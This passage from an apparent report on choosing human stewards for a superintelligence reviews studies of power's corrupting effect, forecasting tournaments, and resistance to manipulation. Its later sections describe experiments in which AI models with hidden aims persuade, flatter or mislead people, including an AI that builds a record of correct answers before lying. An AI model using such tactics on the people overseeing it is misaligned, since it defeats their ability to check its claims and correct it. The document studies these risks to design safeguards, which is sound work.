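Even a perfect test of present character could not show what power would do to it. In two experiments published in 2015, Samuel Bendahan and colleagues made some participants leaders and let them decide how to pay themselves and their followers, who had no say. Leaders could choose an option that was good for the group, or one that raised their own pay but left the group with less in total. Some leaders had more followers than others, and some had more options.

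In the first experiment, which had 478 participants, leaders with more followers or more options were more likely to enrich themselves at the group's expense. In the second, which had 240 participants, the researchers tested leaders' personalities and measured their testosterone before the leaders made a series of decisions. Leaders who scored high on honesty behaved better at first, but their honesty did not protect them from the corrupting effect of power. Corruption was greatest among powerful leaders with high testosterone.

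The sums were small, the followers were strangers, and the leaders' power ended with the session, so the result can't be scaled up to control over a superintelligence. But it is a reason not to choose stewards solely on their past honesty, since even this small amount of power affected people who had scored well.

Other researchers have found that power mostly brings out traits people already have. In 2001 Serena Chen and colleagues seated students in either a professor's chair or a visitor's chair and asked them to divide tasks with a partner. In the professor's chair, students who usually put others' needs first took on more of the work, while more self-interested students left more of it to the partner.

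Katherine DeCelles and colleagues reported a similar pattern in 2012. People could take up to ten points each from a shared pool, and taking too many could leave nothing for anyone. Those who had just written about an ordinary day took about 6.5 points, regardless of how much they cared about being moral. Among those who had written about having power, people who cared a lot about being moral took about 5.5, and people who cared less took about 7.5.

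If that is right, selectors should look harder for good character, because power would make good people better. But sitting in a large chair or remembering a powerful moment is a weak imitation of power, and participants may guess what the researchers expect. John Antonakis, one of Bendahan's co-authors, has criticised such experiments for that reason. Bendahan's leaders had real control over other people's money, which makes his results somewhat more relevant to stewards. Both accounts could be partly true if good character slows the effect of power but doesn't stop it.

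Some people who would misuse power may be especially keen to have it. In 2007 Carnahan and McFarland placed two newspaper advertisements for volunteers, one for "a psychological study of prison life" and the other for a psychological study, without mentioning prison. The people who answered the prison advertisement scored higher on aggressiveness, narcissism and Machiavellianism, and lower on empathy and altruism. An open call for people to control a superintelligence might attract a similar group, which is another reason to approach candidates who haven't applied.

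Evidence from real politicians suggests that accountability matters as well. Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan studied audits of Brazilian town governments that the national government had picked by lottery. Mayors who could stand for re-election misappropriated 27 per cent less money than mayors in their final term. The two groups may have differed in other ways, though the researchers tried to allow for this.

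## Testing judgement with forecasting tournaments

A steward could be honest, kind and hard to corrupt and still make terrible decisions. Judgement is difficult to assess in an interview, so selectors usually infer it from a candidate's reputation and results. For instance, Anthropic's public case for Bernanke's judgement rested mostly on his career, which included one great crisis.

### Why good results can mislead

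People tend to judge a decision by how it turned out. In 1988 the psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey asked students to rate a surgeon's decision to operate on a man with a heart condition. Every version of the story gave the same odds, but the students rated the decision higher when the patient lived. A leader who takes a reckless gamble and wins can gain a reputation for good judgement in the same way.

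Luck matters most when a leader has made few big decisions. Suppose a good leader gets 60 per cent of them right and a mediocre one 50 per cent. After ten decisions each, the good leader will have the better record only about 59 per cent of the time. The mediocre one will be ahead 25 per cent of the time, and otherwise they will tie. After 200 decisions each, the good leader will be ahead about 98 per cent of the time, but hardly anyone makes 200 big decisions.

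Leaders' results also depend on colleagues, predecessors and the state of the economy. Berry and Fowler (2021), in *Leadership or luck?*, tested whether results varied more between leaders than chance alone would produce. They found little evidence that chief executives influence their firms' performance, but political leaders did make a difference, particularly outside democracies. That is a reason to care about stewards' judgement, since stewards might face even fewer checks than a dictator.

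Researchers can separate a manager's contribution from the team's. Stehlík (2025), in *Novel way to measure leadership skills via causal inference (and AI)?*, describes an experiment in which Ben Weidmann and colleagues randomly assigned each manager to several teams and used the members' skills to predict how well each team would do. A manager whose teams kept beating the prediction was probably good at managing. The experiment also found that people who put themselves forward as managers did worse than people picked by lottery, partly because they overrated their own social skills. Nobody could randomly assign heads of government or stewards in this way.

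### How a tournament scores a forecast

Forecasting tournaments are the strongest attempt so far to measure part of judgement directly. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) describes them as competitions on equal terms that show who gives the most accurate probabilities on which topics. Forecasters can answer a hundred questions in a year, which reduces the role of luck in their scores.

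Forecasters have to answer in numbers, because vague words can hide a mistake. In 1961 America's military chiefs thought a planned invasion of Cuba had about a 30 per cent chance of success, and told President Kennedy that it had "a fair chance". *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) reports that Kennedy allegedly took this to mean a higher chance. The invasion failed at the Bay of Pigs.

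Tournaments usually use the Brier score, which is based on the squared gap between the stated probability and what happened. Zero is a perfect score, 2 is the worst possible, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.5. In November 2011, the organisers of one tournament asked whether Bashar al-Assad would still be president of Syria at the end of January, and he was. A forecaster who had said 75 per cent was off by 0.25 on "yes" and by 0.25 on "no". Squaring each gap and adding them gives a score of 0.125. A forecaster who had said 95 per cent scored 0.005.

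| Forecast that Assad would stay | Score if he stayed | Score if he fell | Average score if the real chance was 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.125 | 1.125 | 0.375 |
| 95% | 0.005 | 1.805 | 0.455 |

The last column shows that the bolder forecaster, who did better this time, would do worse over many questions of the same kind. The best strategy is therefore to state what one really believes, without exaggerating. This makes a tournament much harder to fake than a personality test, because a candidate who knows what the selectors want still has to predict events correctly.

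### The Good Judgment Project

From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, ran forecasting tournaments for five university teams. The Good Judgment Project, led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won by a wide margin every year. Its thousands of volunteers made more than a million forecasts on over 500 questions.

*The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) covers 743 of these volunteers, who took part in both of the first two years and made at least 30 predictions. They all had degrees, and they did well on intelligence tests. On average, each attempted 121 of the 199 questions. Their average Brier score was 0.30, while giving every possible answer an equal chance would have scored 0.53.

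Differences in skill appeared early and lasted. After the first 25 questions closed, the researchers picked out the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters. On the remaining questions, the gap between the two groups averaged about half a standard deviation over the whole two years.

At the end of each year the project also named its top 2 per cent "superforecasters" and put them in elite teams. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, reports that roughly 70 per cent of them were still in the top 2 per cent a year later. If their success had been pure luck, only about 2 per cent would have stayed there. The elite teams may explain some of this persistence, since working with able colleagues makes people more accurate.

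Among all the forecasters, accuracy in one year correlated .65 with accuracy in the next. If scores follow a bell curve, the more accurate of two forecasters in one year would also be more accurate the next year about 73 times in 100. By the same measure, the candidate who did better in a structured interview would do better in the job about 64 times in 100. But it is easier to predict forecasting from past forecasting than to predict performance in a whole job from an interview.

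Mellers and colleagues also looked at what the accurate forecasters had in common:

| What the researchers measured | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| How often people revised their forecasts | .49 |
| Time spent on a question before forecasting | .30 |
| Working in a team | .30 |
| Intelligence | .22 |
| Political knowledge | .22 |
| Training in probability | .17 |
| Open-mindedness, by questionnaire | .10 |

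People's own account of their open-mindedness therefore predicted their accuracy much less well than how often they changed their forecasts. That matters for Harms's search for stewards who can change their minds. But frequent revision helps partly because later forecasts draw on newer information, and its effect disappeared when the researchers counted only each person's first forecast.

The researchers assigned people to teams and training at random, so the teams and training probably caused some of the improvement. Good forecasters also seem to approach questions differently. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) contrasts superforecasters, who break a question into parts, with people who reason that North Korea is crazy and so 90 per cent likely to start a war.

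Predictions based only on the tests people took before the tournament had a correlation of .31 with their later accuracy, about the same as integrity tests have with job performance. Adding information about people's working conditions and habits raised the correlation to .64. Watching people work was more informative than testing them beforehand, but it took two years.

*The Forecasting Proficiency Test* attempts a short cut. Its developers report that a one-hour test explains 75 per cent of the variance in forecasters' accuracy, equivalent to a correlation of about .87. That is remarkably high for such a short test, and a selector would want to see the result repeated with new people before relying on it.

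### What the scores leave out

A tournament gives entrants the questions and doesn't test what they would do with the answers. A person could predict a famine accurately and not care about it, or predict a coup in order to join it. Sam Bankman-Fried knew the odds of the hypothetical game in which he said he would gamble the world. His mistake was being willing to play, which a Brier score would not have revealed.

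Most tournament questions are about what will happen, while a leader has to judge what would happen if they acted. Such judgements are hard to score because nobody sees the result of the choice the leader rejected. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the Forecasting Research Institute is working on this problem with the strategy game Freeciv. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and compare the results. They are using the game to test AI systems. A selector could test people the same way, though success in a game would be weak evidence of judgement in government.

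The project's volunteers also worked under little pressure. They could skip questions, and their pay didn't depend on their accuracy. Professional intelligence analysts face more pressure, and Mellers and colleagues describe how they tend to overcorrect for their last mistake. They are more likely to raise an alarm after critics blame them for missing a threat, as with the attacks of 11 September 2001, and more likely to stay quiet after being blamed for a false alarm, as with Iraq's supposed weapons. A steward would probably face even worse pressure and couldn't skip questions.

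Tournaments are particularly poor at testing judgement about rare disasters. One forecaster might put the chance of a catastrophe this year at 1 per cent and another at 0.1 per cent. If nothing happens, their Brier scores differ by only about 0.0002, although a tenfold difference in the risk could completely change what a steward should do. IARPA also chose questions for the project that had reasonable answers between 10 and 90 per cent.

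Nearly all the questions closed within a year, but stewards would have to think in decades. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people, both superforecasters and specialists, about long-term dangers such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate on the 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025. On these questions, which covered three years at most, a superforecaster's record was therefore no better a guide than specialist knowledge.

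Forecasters have done especially badly on AI, the subject a steward of superintelligence would most need to understand. Astral Codex Ten notes that the best forecasters, human and AI, have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026 they gave AI only a 5 per cent chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous mathematical questions, within the year. AI has since solved one. Events with a 5 per cent chance do sometimes happen, but errors that always go in the same direction suggest a flaw in the method. Good forecasters usually start from how often similar things have happened before, which works badly when the past is a poor guide.

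### Decision-making competence and wise reasoning

Psychologists have developed other tests for some of what forecasting tournaments don't measure. In 2007 Wändi Bruine de Bruin, Andrew Parker and Baruch Fischhoff published a test of decision-making competence, which measures how well people avoid common errors. For example, it checks whether people give the same answer when the wording of a problem changes, whether they abandon a failing plan they have already paid for, and how accurately they judge their own knowledge.

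The researchers gave the test to 360 adults and asked them about bad experiences that better decisions might have prevented, from missing a flight to going bankrupt. People with higher scores reported fewer of them. The correlation was about .29, and the link remained after the researchers accounted for intelligence and social background. This is useful evidence from outside the laboratory, but it relies on self-reports, and some of those who went bankrupt were just unlucky. Avoiding bankruptcy is also very different from making good decisions for millions of strangers.

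Igor Grossmann and colleagues have tried to measure wisdom by asking people to talk through a conflict, then scoring how far they recognise the limits of their own knowledge, consider other people's viewpoints, expect circumstances to change and look for a compromise. This comes closer than forecasting to testing whether someone weighs other people's interests. In a 2013 study of 241 Americans, the wiser reasoners were more satisfied with their lives, had better relationships and tended to live longer. Intelligence had no such link with well-being. But these are benefits to the wise reasoners themselves, and the study didn't measure how anyone treated people under their control.

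A candidate who has read about the scoring could also learn to mention compromise and other viewpoints. And people reason more wisely about some problems than others. In 2014 Grossmann and Ethan Kross found that people reasoned more wisely about a friend's unfaithful partner than about their own. The difference disappeared when they looked at their own problem as an outsider would. A steward deciding whether to give up power would be judging their own case, so a selector should test candidates on problems where they have something to lose.

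### When AI forecasts as well as the best people

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the AI systems were being compared with old human results. Good Judgment has an interest in the outcome because it sells human forecasts, but the institute also acknowledges the problem.

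In later tournaments, people and machines competed at the same time. On 5 September 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a contest with hundreds of entrants, for the first time. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that one man in Texas built the winner in under 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals led by 0.26 points a question, too little to distinguish from chance. They had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot individually.

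AI now matches the best human forecasters on questions that close within a few months, so unsupervised tournaments are nearly useless as tests of people. A mediocre forecaster could copy an AI's answers and finish near the top, and nobody can supervise a candidate for a whole year. A supervised hour-long test would measure the candidate's own skill. But stewards would have AI in the job, so their unaided skill may not be what matters.

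Letting every candidate use AI creates a different problem, because a high score may then mostly measure the tool. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) cites an experiment with 991 people in which an AI assistant made their forecasts 24 to 28 per cent more accurate. Even a version that the researchers had deliberately made overconfident helped. If all the candidates have the same tool, the remaining differences in their scores may reflect a more useful skill, that of knowing when to trust it.

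A selector could test for this skill by planting errors in some of the AI's answers and seeing which candidates notice. They would also need to check that candidates don't simply distrust everything, since someone who rejects every answer would also reject the wrong ones. But people can only plant errors they understand, so a candidate who catches all of them might still miss the mistakes of a superintelligence.

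## Experiments on resistance to manipulation

A steward may also have to deal with people or AI systems that plant errors on purpose. Manipulation resistance is the capacity to keep one's judgement under deception, flattery, pressure, bribery or blackmail. The board that judged Oppenheimer in 1954 concluded from three incidents that he lacked it. Researchers have since tried to measure parts of it with questionnaires and experiments. Their results help a vetter only if resistance is a fairly stable trait, so that people who resist one attempt tend to resist the next.

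### Fooled, flattered, frightened or bought

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) distinguishes rational persuasion, which offers facts and reasons that people can examine, from manipulation, which bypasses their ability to reason. It treats deception as a kind of manipulation that deliberately causes false beliefs. Coercion forcibly limits a person's choices.

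The ability to resist one kind of influence may not help against another. Checking the facts protects a steward from lies but not from flattery, which can be true, and an invented deadline leaves no time to check. People who take bribes or give in to blackmail usually understand the situation very well, as do spies who volunteer, so being good at spotting forged documents might not stop an official from selling secrets. An official who would never take a bribe might still believe a forgery.

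*The Susceptibility to Persuasion Strategies Among Arab Muslims* uses a questionnaire that gives people separate scores for six tactics: returning favours, keeping commitments, liking, scarcity, following the crowd and obeying authority. For example, people rate how far they agree that they try to repay favours and to do everything they have promised. A manipulator can exploit both habits, but most selectors would want a steward who keeps promises.

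*When LLMs Manipulate* (2026) describes an experiment that tested several tactics on the same people. Each of 120 volunteers completed twelve tasks with an AI, which invoked experts or officials in some tasks and created fear or time pressure in others. Twelve tasks are too few to give one person a reliable score for each tactic. Researchers can't ethically blackmail volunteers, so the evidence on blackmail comes from real cases.

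### What the questionnaires predict

Modic, Anderson and Palomäki (2018), in *We will make you like our research*, built a general scale of susceptibility to persuasion, mainly to study why people fall for scams. The scale has 54 statements in ten groups, on subjects such as self-control, thrill-seeking, social pressure and need for cognition (a liking for effortful thought). They took the statements from existing questionnaires and kept those that fitted together in the answers of 779 people recruited online.

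They planned to check the scale against scams that people said they had believed, answered or lost money to. This is a weak check, because someone who never noticed a scam would count as resistant to it.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) used the same scale in three experiments in which an AI tried to change people's answers to questions about science, logic and general knowledge. Someone who scored higher than about 84 per cent of the others was 3.9 percentage points more likely to give in than someone with an average score. Most of this difference came from need for cognition, since people who disliked hard thinking gave in more often. The link between scores and giving in was weak and inconsistent within each experiment and became clear only when the researchers combined all three. People filled in the scale after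 talking to the AI, which may have affected their scores.

The Gullibility Scale is shorter, with twelve statements about how easily people are persuaded and how well they notice signs of untrustworthiness. *I should have known better* (Teunisse, Case and colleagues, 2020) tested it on scam victims and members of a sceptics' society. These are extreme groups, and a person who has just lost money to a fraudster will naturally admit to being easy to fool.

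A later test avoided that problem by measuring gullibility first. George, Teunisse and Case (2020), in *Gotcha! Behavioural validation of the Gullibility Scale*, gave the questionnaire to 219 psychology students and sent them fake phishing emails six weeks later. The students who clicked had scored higher on average. This is evidence that the questionnaire predicts behaviour, but a difference between two averages doesn't show how often it would be wrong about individual candidates.

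Some of the highest correlations come from research on misinformation. *Development and validation of the Misinformation Susceptibility Self-Report (MiSS)* reports that scores on 15 questions about people's own habits correlated at .52 to .64 with their ability to tell true headlines and claims from false ones. These correlations are well above the validity of integrity tests, but a manipulator, unlike a false headline, can adapt to the target and try again.

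Roozenbeek, Maertens and colleagues (2022), in *Susceptibility to misinformation is consistent across question framings and response modes*, found that the format of misinformation tests made little difference to the results, which suggests the tests measure something stable. However, people's bias towards their own side explained their scores better than analytical thinking did. A candidate may therefore look resistant only because the false claims in the test favour the other side.

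Candidates can also fake their answers to all these questionnaires, as they can on other personality tests.

### Do some groups resist better?

The political scientist Alexander Coppock argues in *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022) that persuasive messages move most groups in the same direction and by similar amounts. He draws on randomised experiments about political issues. Supporters and opponents of a policy both move a little towards the message, so they stay about as far apart as before.

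In 59 experiments that Coppock and two colleagues reported in 2020, political advertisements moved opinions of presidential candidates by only about a twentieth of a point on a five-point scale, and the effect varied little with the viewer's party. In a 2018 study, he and two other colleagues showed newspaper opinion articles to the public and to a group of professionals, including journalists, academics and congressional staff. Both groups moved towards the writers' views, and the change lasted at least a month.

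If Coppock is right, a selector can't expect much protection from choosing people by party, age or education. But individuals may still differ even when group averages are similar. Each person in such an experiment usually sees one message once, so the researcher can't tell whether someone who wasn't persuaded resists persuasion in general or only that message. Finding a stable trait requires repeated attempts to persuade the same people. Coppock's evidence is also about open argument, and people may differ more in how they respond to lies or threats.

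### Fake phishing emails at work

Employers already make repeated attempts of this kind. They send staff imitations of phishing emails, which try to trick people into clicking harmful links, and record who clicks. Employees may know such tests happen, but not when.

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) covers 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, an American hospital system. The hospital sent each of them one fake phishing email a month for eight months in 2023. In the first month 9.7 per cent clicked the link, and by the end 56 per cent had clicked at least once. About half of the people who passed the first test therefore failed a later one.

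Only 1.8 per cent of recipients fell for an email about their Outlook password, but 30.8 per cent fell for one about holiday policy. A selector who tested candidates with the password email would conclude that nearly all of them were careful.

The figures are some evidence of a trait. If all employees had been equally likely to fall for any given email, about two-thirds would have clicked at least once and roughly 1 per cent would have clicked four times or more. In fact, 56 per cent clicked at least once and 3.5 per cent clicked four times or more, so there were more repeat clickers, and more people who never clicked, than chance would produce. Some of the difference may come from how much email people read. A clean record over eight months would hardly single out a candidate, since 44 per cent of the staff had one.

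Phishing training made little difference in a hospital study by Ho and colleagues. Employees who saw a lesson after clicking on a simulated phishing email had a failure rate only 1.7 percentage points lower than a group that got no lessons. The study found no sign that recently completing the hospital's compulsory annual training helped either. More than half of visits to the lesson page lasted under ten seconds, so the poor result is partly due to people ignoring the lesson. Employees who completed interactive lessons were 19 per cent less likely to click later, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

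Lain and colleagues had found worse results from training in *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), a study of about 14,000 employees at another large organisation. In the group offered voluntary training after a click, 801 people clicked on two or more dangerous emails, compared with 647 in the group without it. The training may have given people a false sense of security.

For a group of stewards, the damage depends on how many of them an attacker has to fool. If five people of average caution received the holiday email and decided independently, the chance that at least one clicked would be 84 per cent, and the chance that all five did would be about 0.3 per cent.

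### Persuasion by AI

An AI can hold a conversation, answer objections and try again. In 2025 Francesco Salvi and colleagues reported an experiment in which 900 people debated either another person or the AI model GPT-4. When GPT-4 was given a few personal facts about its opponent, such as age, education and politics, the odds that the opponent moved towards its view were 81 per cent higher than in debates between people. Without those facts, it was about as persuasive as a human.

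Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, recruited 1,242 people. They paid quiz takers for correct answers and paid human persuaders for getting quiz takers to choose a particular answer. Quiz takers chose the persuader's answer 67.5 per cent of the time when the persuader was the AI model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 59.9 per cent when it was a person. When Claude argued for wrong answers, quiz takers' accuracy was 15.1 percentage points lower than that of people who took the quiz alone.

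In that experiment, some people went along with 10 per cent of Claude's attempts and others with all of them. But each person answered only ten questions, and luck alone could account for roughly half of the variation. The rest may reflect differences in knowledge as well as in resistance.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 people. Training a model to persuade increased its persuasive effect by up to 51 per cent, and better instructions increased it by up to 27 per cent. Personal information had a smaller effect, which makes Salvi's result look less general. The methods that made a model more persuasive also made its claims less accurate.

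At the end of 2025 it was still unclear whether AI was more persuasive than people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined a small number of studies and found no overall difference, though the results depended heavily on the model and the setting.

The strongest evidence so far comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which compared newer models with ordinary people, winners of a persuasion contest, professional fundraisers and elite debaters, including four world champions. In text conversations about British policy, AI shifted people's views by about 13 points on a 100-point scale, while the debaters shifted them by about 8. None of the 275 people who tried to persuade others in the paper's first two studies was clearly better than AI. In a separate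 test, AI raised donations to a children's charity by 21 pence out of a £1 bonus, and the fundraisers raised them by 7 pence.

AI seems to have been more persuasive mainly because it said more. It made about 37 checkable claims in a conversation, and the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Listeners' sense of whether a persuader had lied was almost unrelated to the share of the persuader's claims that were false (a correlation of .05).

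Knowledge offered only modest protection. AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among people who knew a good deal about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew less. These figures compare AI with human persuaders, so they don't show how much knowledge protects someone from persuasion in general. Jones and colleagues asked participants about their expertise in physics, logic and probability. Those who claimed more expertise were more accurate at the start, but an AI could change their answers as easily as those of other participants.

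Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies with 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India, using an AI that had a hidden aim in conversations about public policy, finance or health. The AI's effects differed between topics and between countries, so a test about politics might not show how well a candidate would handle a conversation about money. How often the AI used manipulative tactics didn't consistently predict whether it succeeded, so an observer can't judge the danger just by counting the tactics.

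Flattery may be an exception. In the conversations that Jones and colleagues analysed, persuaders who flattered people were more likely to succeed, and those who appealed to authority were more likely to fail. The researchers didn't assign these tactics at random, so flattery may not have caused the success.

### Resisting without closing one's mind

A candidate who never changed their mind would get a perfect score on any test in which the adviser always lies, but would make a bad steward. Liu and colleagues avoided this problem by having persuaders argue for the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others.

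When Claude was the persuader, people chose its answer 89 per cent of the time when it was right and 46 per cent when it was wrong, a gap of 43 points. With human persuaders, the figures were 85 and 35 per cent, a gap of 50. Selectors should give this gap more weight than how often a candidate gives in. But the gap partly reflects what people already knew, so a fair test would need questions that are equally hard for every candidate.

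Whether stubbornness helps depends on how honest the adviser is. People who took the quiz alone got 70 per cent of the answers right. People with Claude got 82 per cent when it argued for the truth and 55 per cent when it lied. If it lied half the time, they would average about 69 per cent, and would do just as well by ignoring it. But if it lied on only one question in ten, with the same effect each time, they would score about 80 per cent, and someone who ignored it would score about ten points lower.

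People can apparently learn some of this discernment. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) reports that a lesson of about 15 minutes, in which people played the part of a language model in training, reduced the effect of AI persuasion. Participants also viewed ethical AI recommendations more positively, so they hadn't just become suspicious of everything. But neither their knowledge of AI nor their trust in it predicted who would be persuaded, so a selector couldn't use those scores to screen candidates.

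People were more likely to keep a correct answer when they were confident in it. Jones and colleagues estimated that AI could talk people out of a correct answer 82 per cent of the time when they were 50 per cent confident, and 60 per cent of the time when they were 90 per cent confident. For wrong answers, the rate fell only from 83 to 77 per cent. However, 45 per cent of the answers that people gave with at least 90 per cent confidence were wrong, so a selector shouldn't choose candidates on confidence alone.

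### What a short test leaves out

Most of these experiments used strangers, small sums and conversations lasting a few minutes. Akbulut and colleagues point out that researchers can't ethically cause real harm to measure it. High stakes might make a steward more careful than someone answering a quiz, but they would also give an adversary reason to spend months studying the steward's habits, friends and fears.

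A patient adversary could also start by being honest. In one experiment by Jones and colleagues, an AI first gave a person either four right answers or four wrong ones, then argued against a correct answer that the person had felt sure of. Some people learned after each of the first four questions whether the AI was right, and others didn't.

| The AI's earlier answers | Gave in, with feedback | Gave in, without feedback |
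|---|---|---|
| All right | 67% | 38% |
| All wrong | 21% | 48% |

Feedback protected people from an AI that had always lied, but it made them more vulnerable to one that lied only at the end. A selector who watched a candidate reject a clumsy liar would learn little about how they would treat an adviser with a spotless record. People were also poor at telling whether a misleading AI was mistaken or following instructions to mislead them.

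Longer contact could make people either more or less resistant. Liu and colleagues found that Claude's success fell by about one point with each question, apparently because people noticed when it was wrong. Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants five to ten months later and found that AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. But those people had usually discussed an issue with the AI only once or a few times, while a steward might talk to an AI every day.

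The tester's skill also limits what these experiments can show. A candidate who resists a professional interrogator, or the best AI of 2026, has shown only that they can resist that opponent. Testing whether they could resist a superintelligence would require already having something just as persuasive.

### Delay, outside advice and written reasons

A safer arrangement would protect stewards even if they are no harder to manipulate than other people. The simplest protection is a warning. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested a general warning that AI can be biased or have instructions to persuade, and a specific one that revealed which side the AI would take. Stewards would rarely know in advance which side an AI would take.

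Software that points out manipulation may help less than people expect. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an AI helper that flags manipulative tactics during a conversation, but in its experiment, the number of detection errors people made did not differ significantly between conditions.

Outside advice is more promising if the advisers can check the facts for themselves. Feedback cut the success of a consistently wrong AI from 48 to 21 per cent, a much larger difference than any questionnaire predicted. To catch an AI that lies only about important decisions, advisers would have to check the current claim instead of relying on the AI's record. They would also need sources that the AI doesn't control.

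Delay gives advisers time to check and lets the effect of a single conversation fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues made AI write at about the speed and length of a human debater, it was no longer more persuasive than the debaters, but it was still about as persuasive as they were. A manipulator can also invent an emergency to get round a waiting period, so a group should decide beforehand what counts as an emergency.

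These measures do little against bribery and blackmail, because the steward already knows what is happening. Requiring several people to agree makes both harder for an attacker. The history of gay employees suggests that a steward who can report a threat without automatically losing the post has less reason to give in to it.

Making stewards write down their reasons may not protect them either. Jones and colleagues asked everyone to explain their final answer, and many still adopted a false one. The record is more useful to other people, who can check the claims behind a decision without having been in the conversation. Checking 37 claims after every conversation would take a long time. Hackenburg's slower AI made about 12, so a rule that kept the adviser's messages short would make checking easier, although the stewards would lose some of the information they wanted from it.
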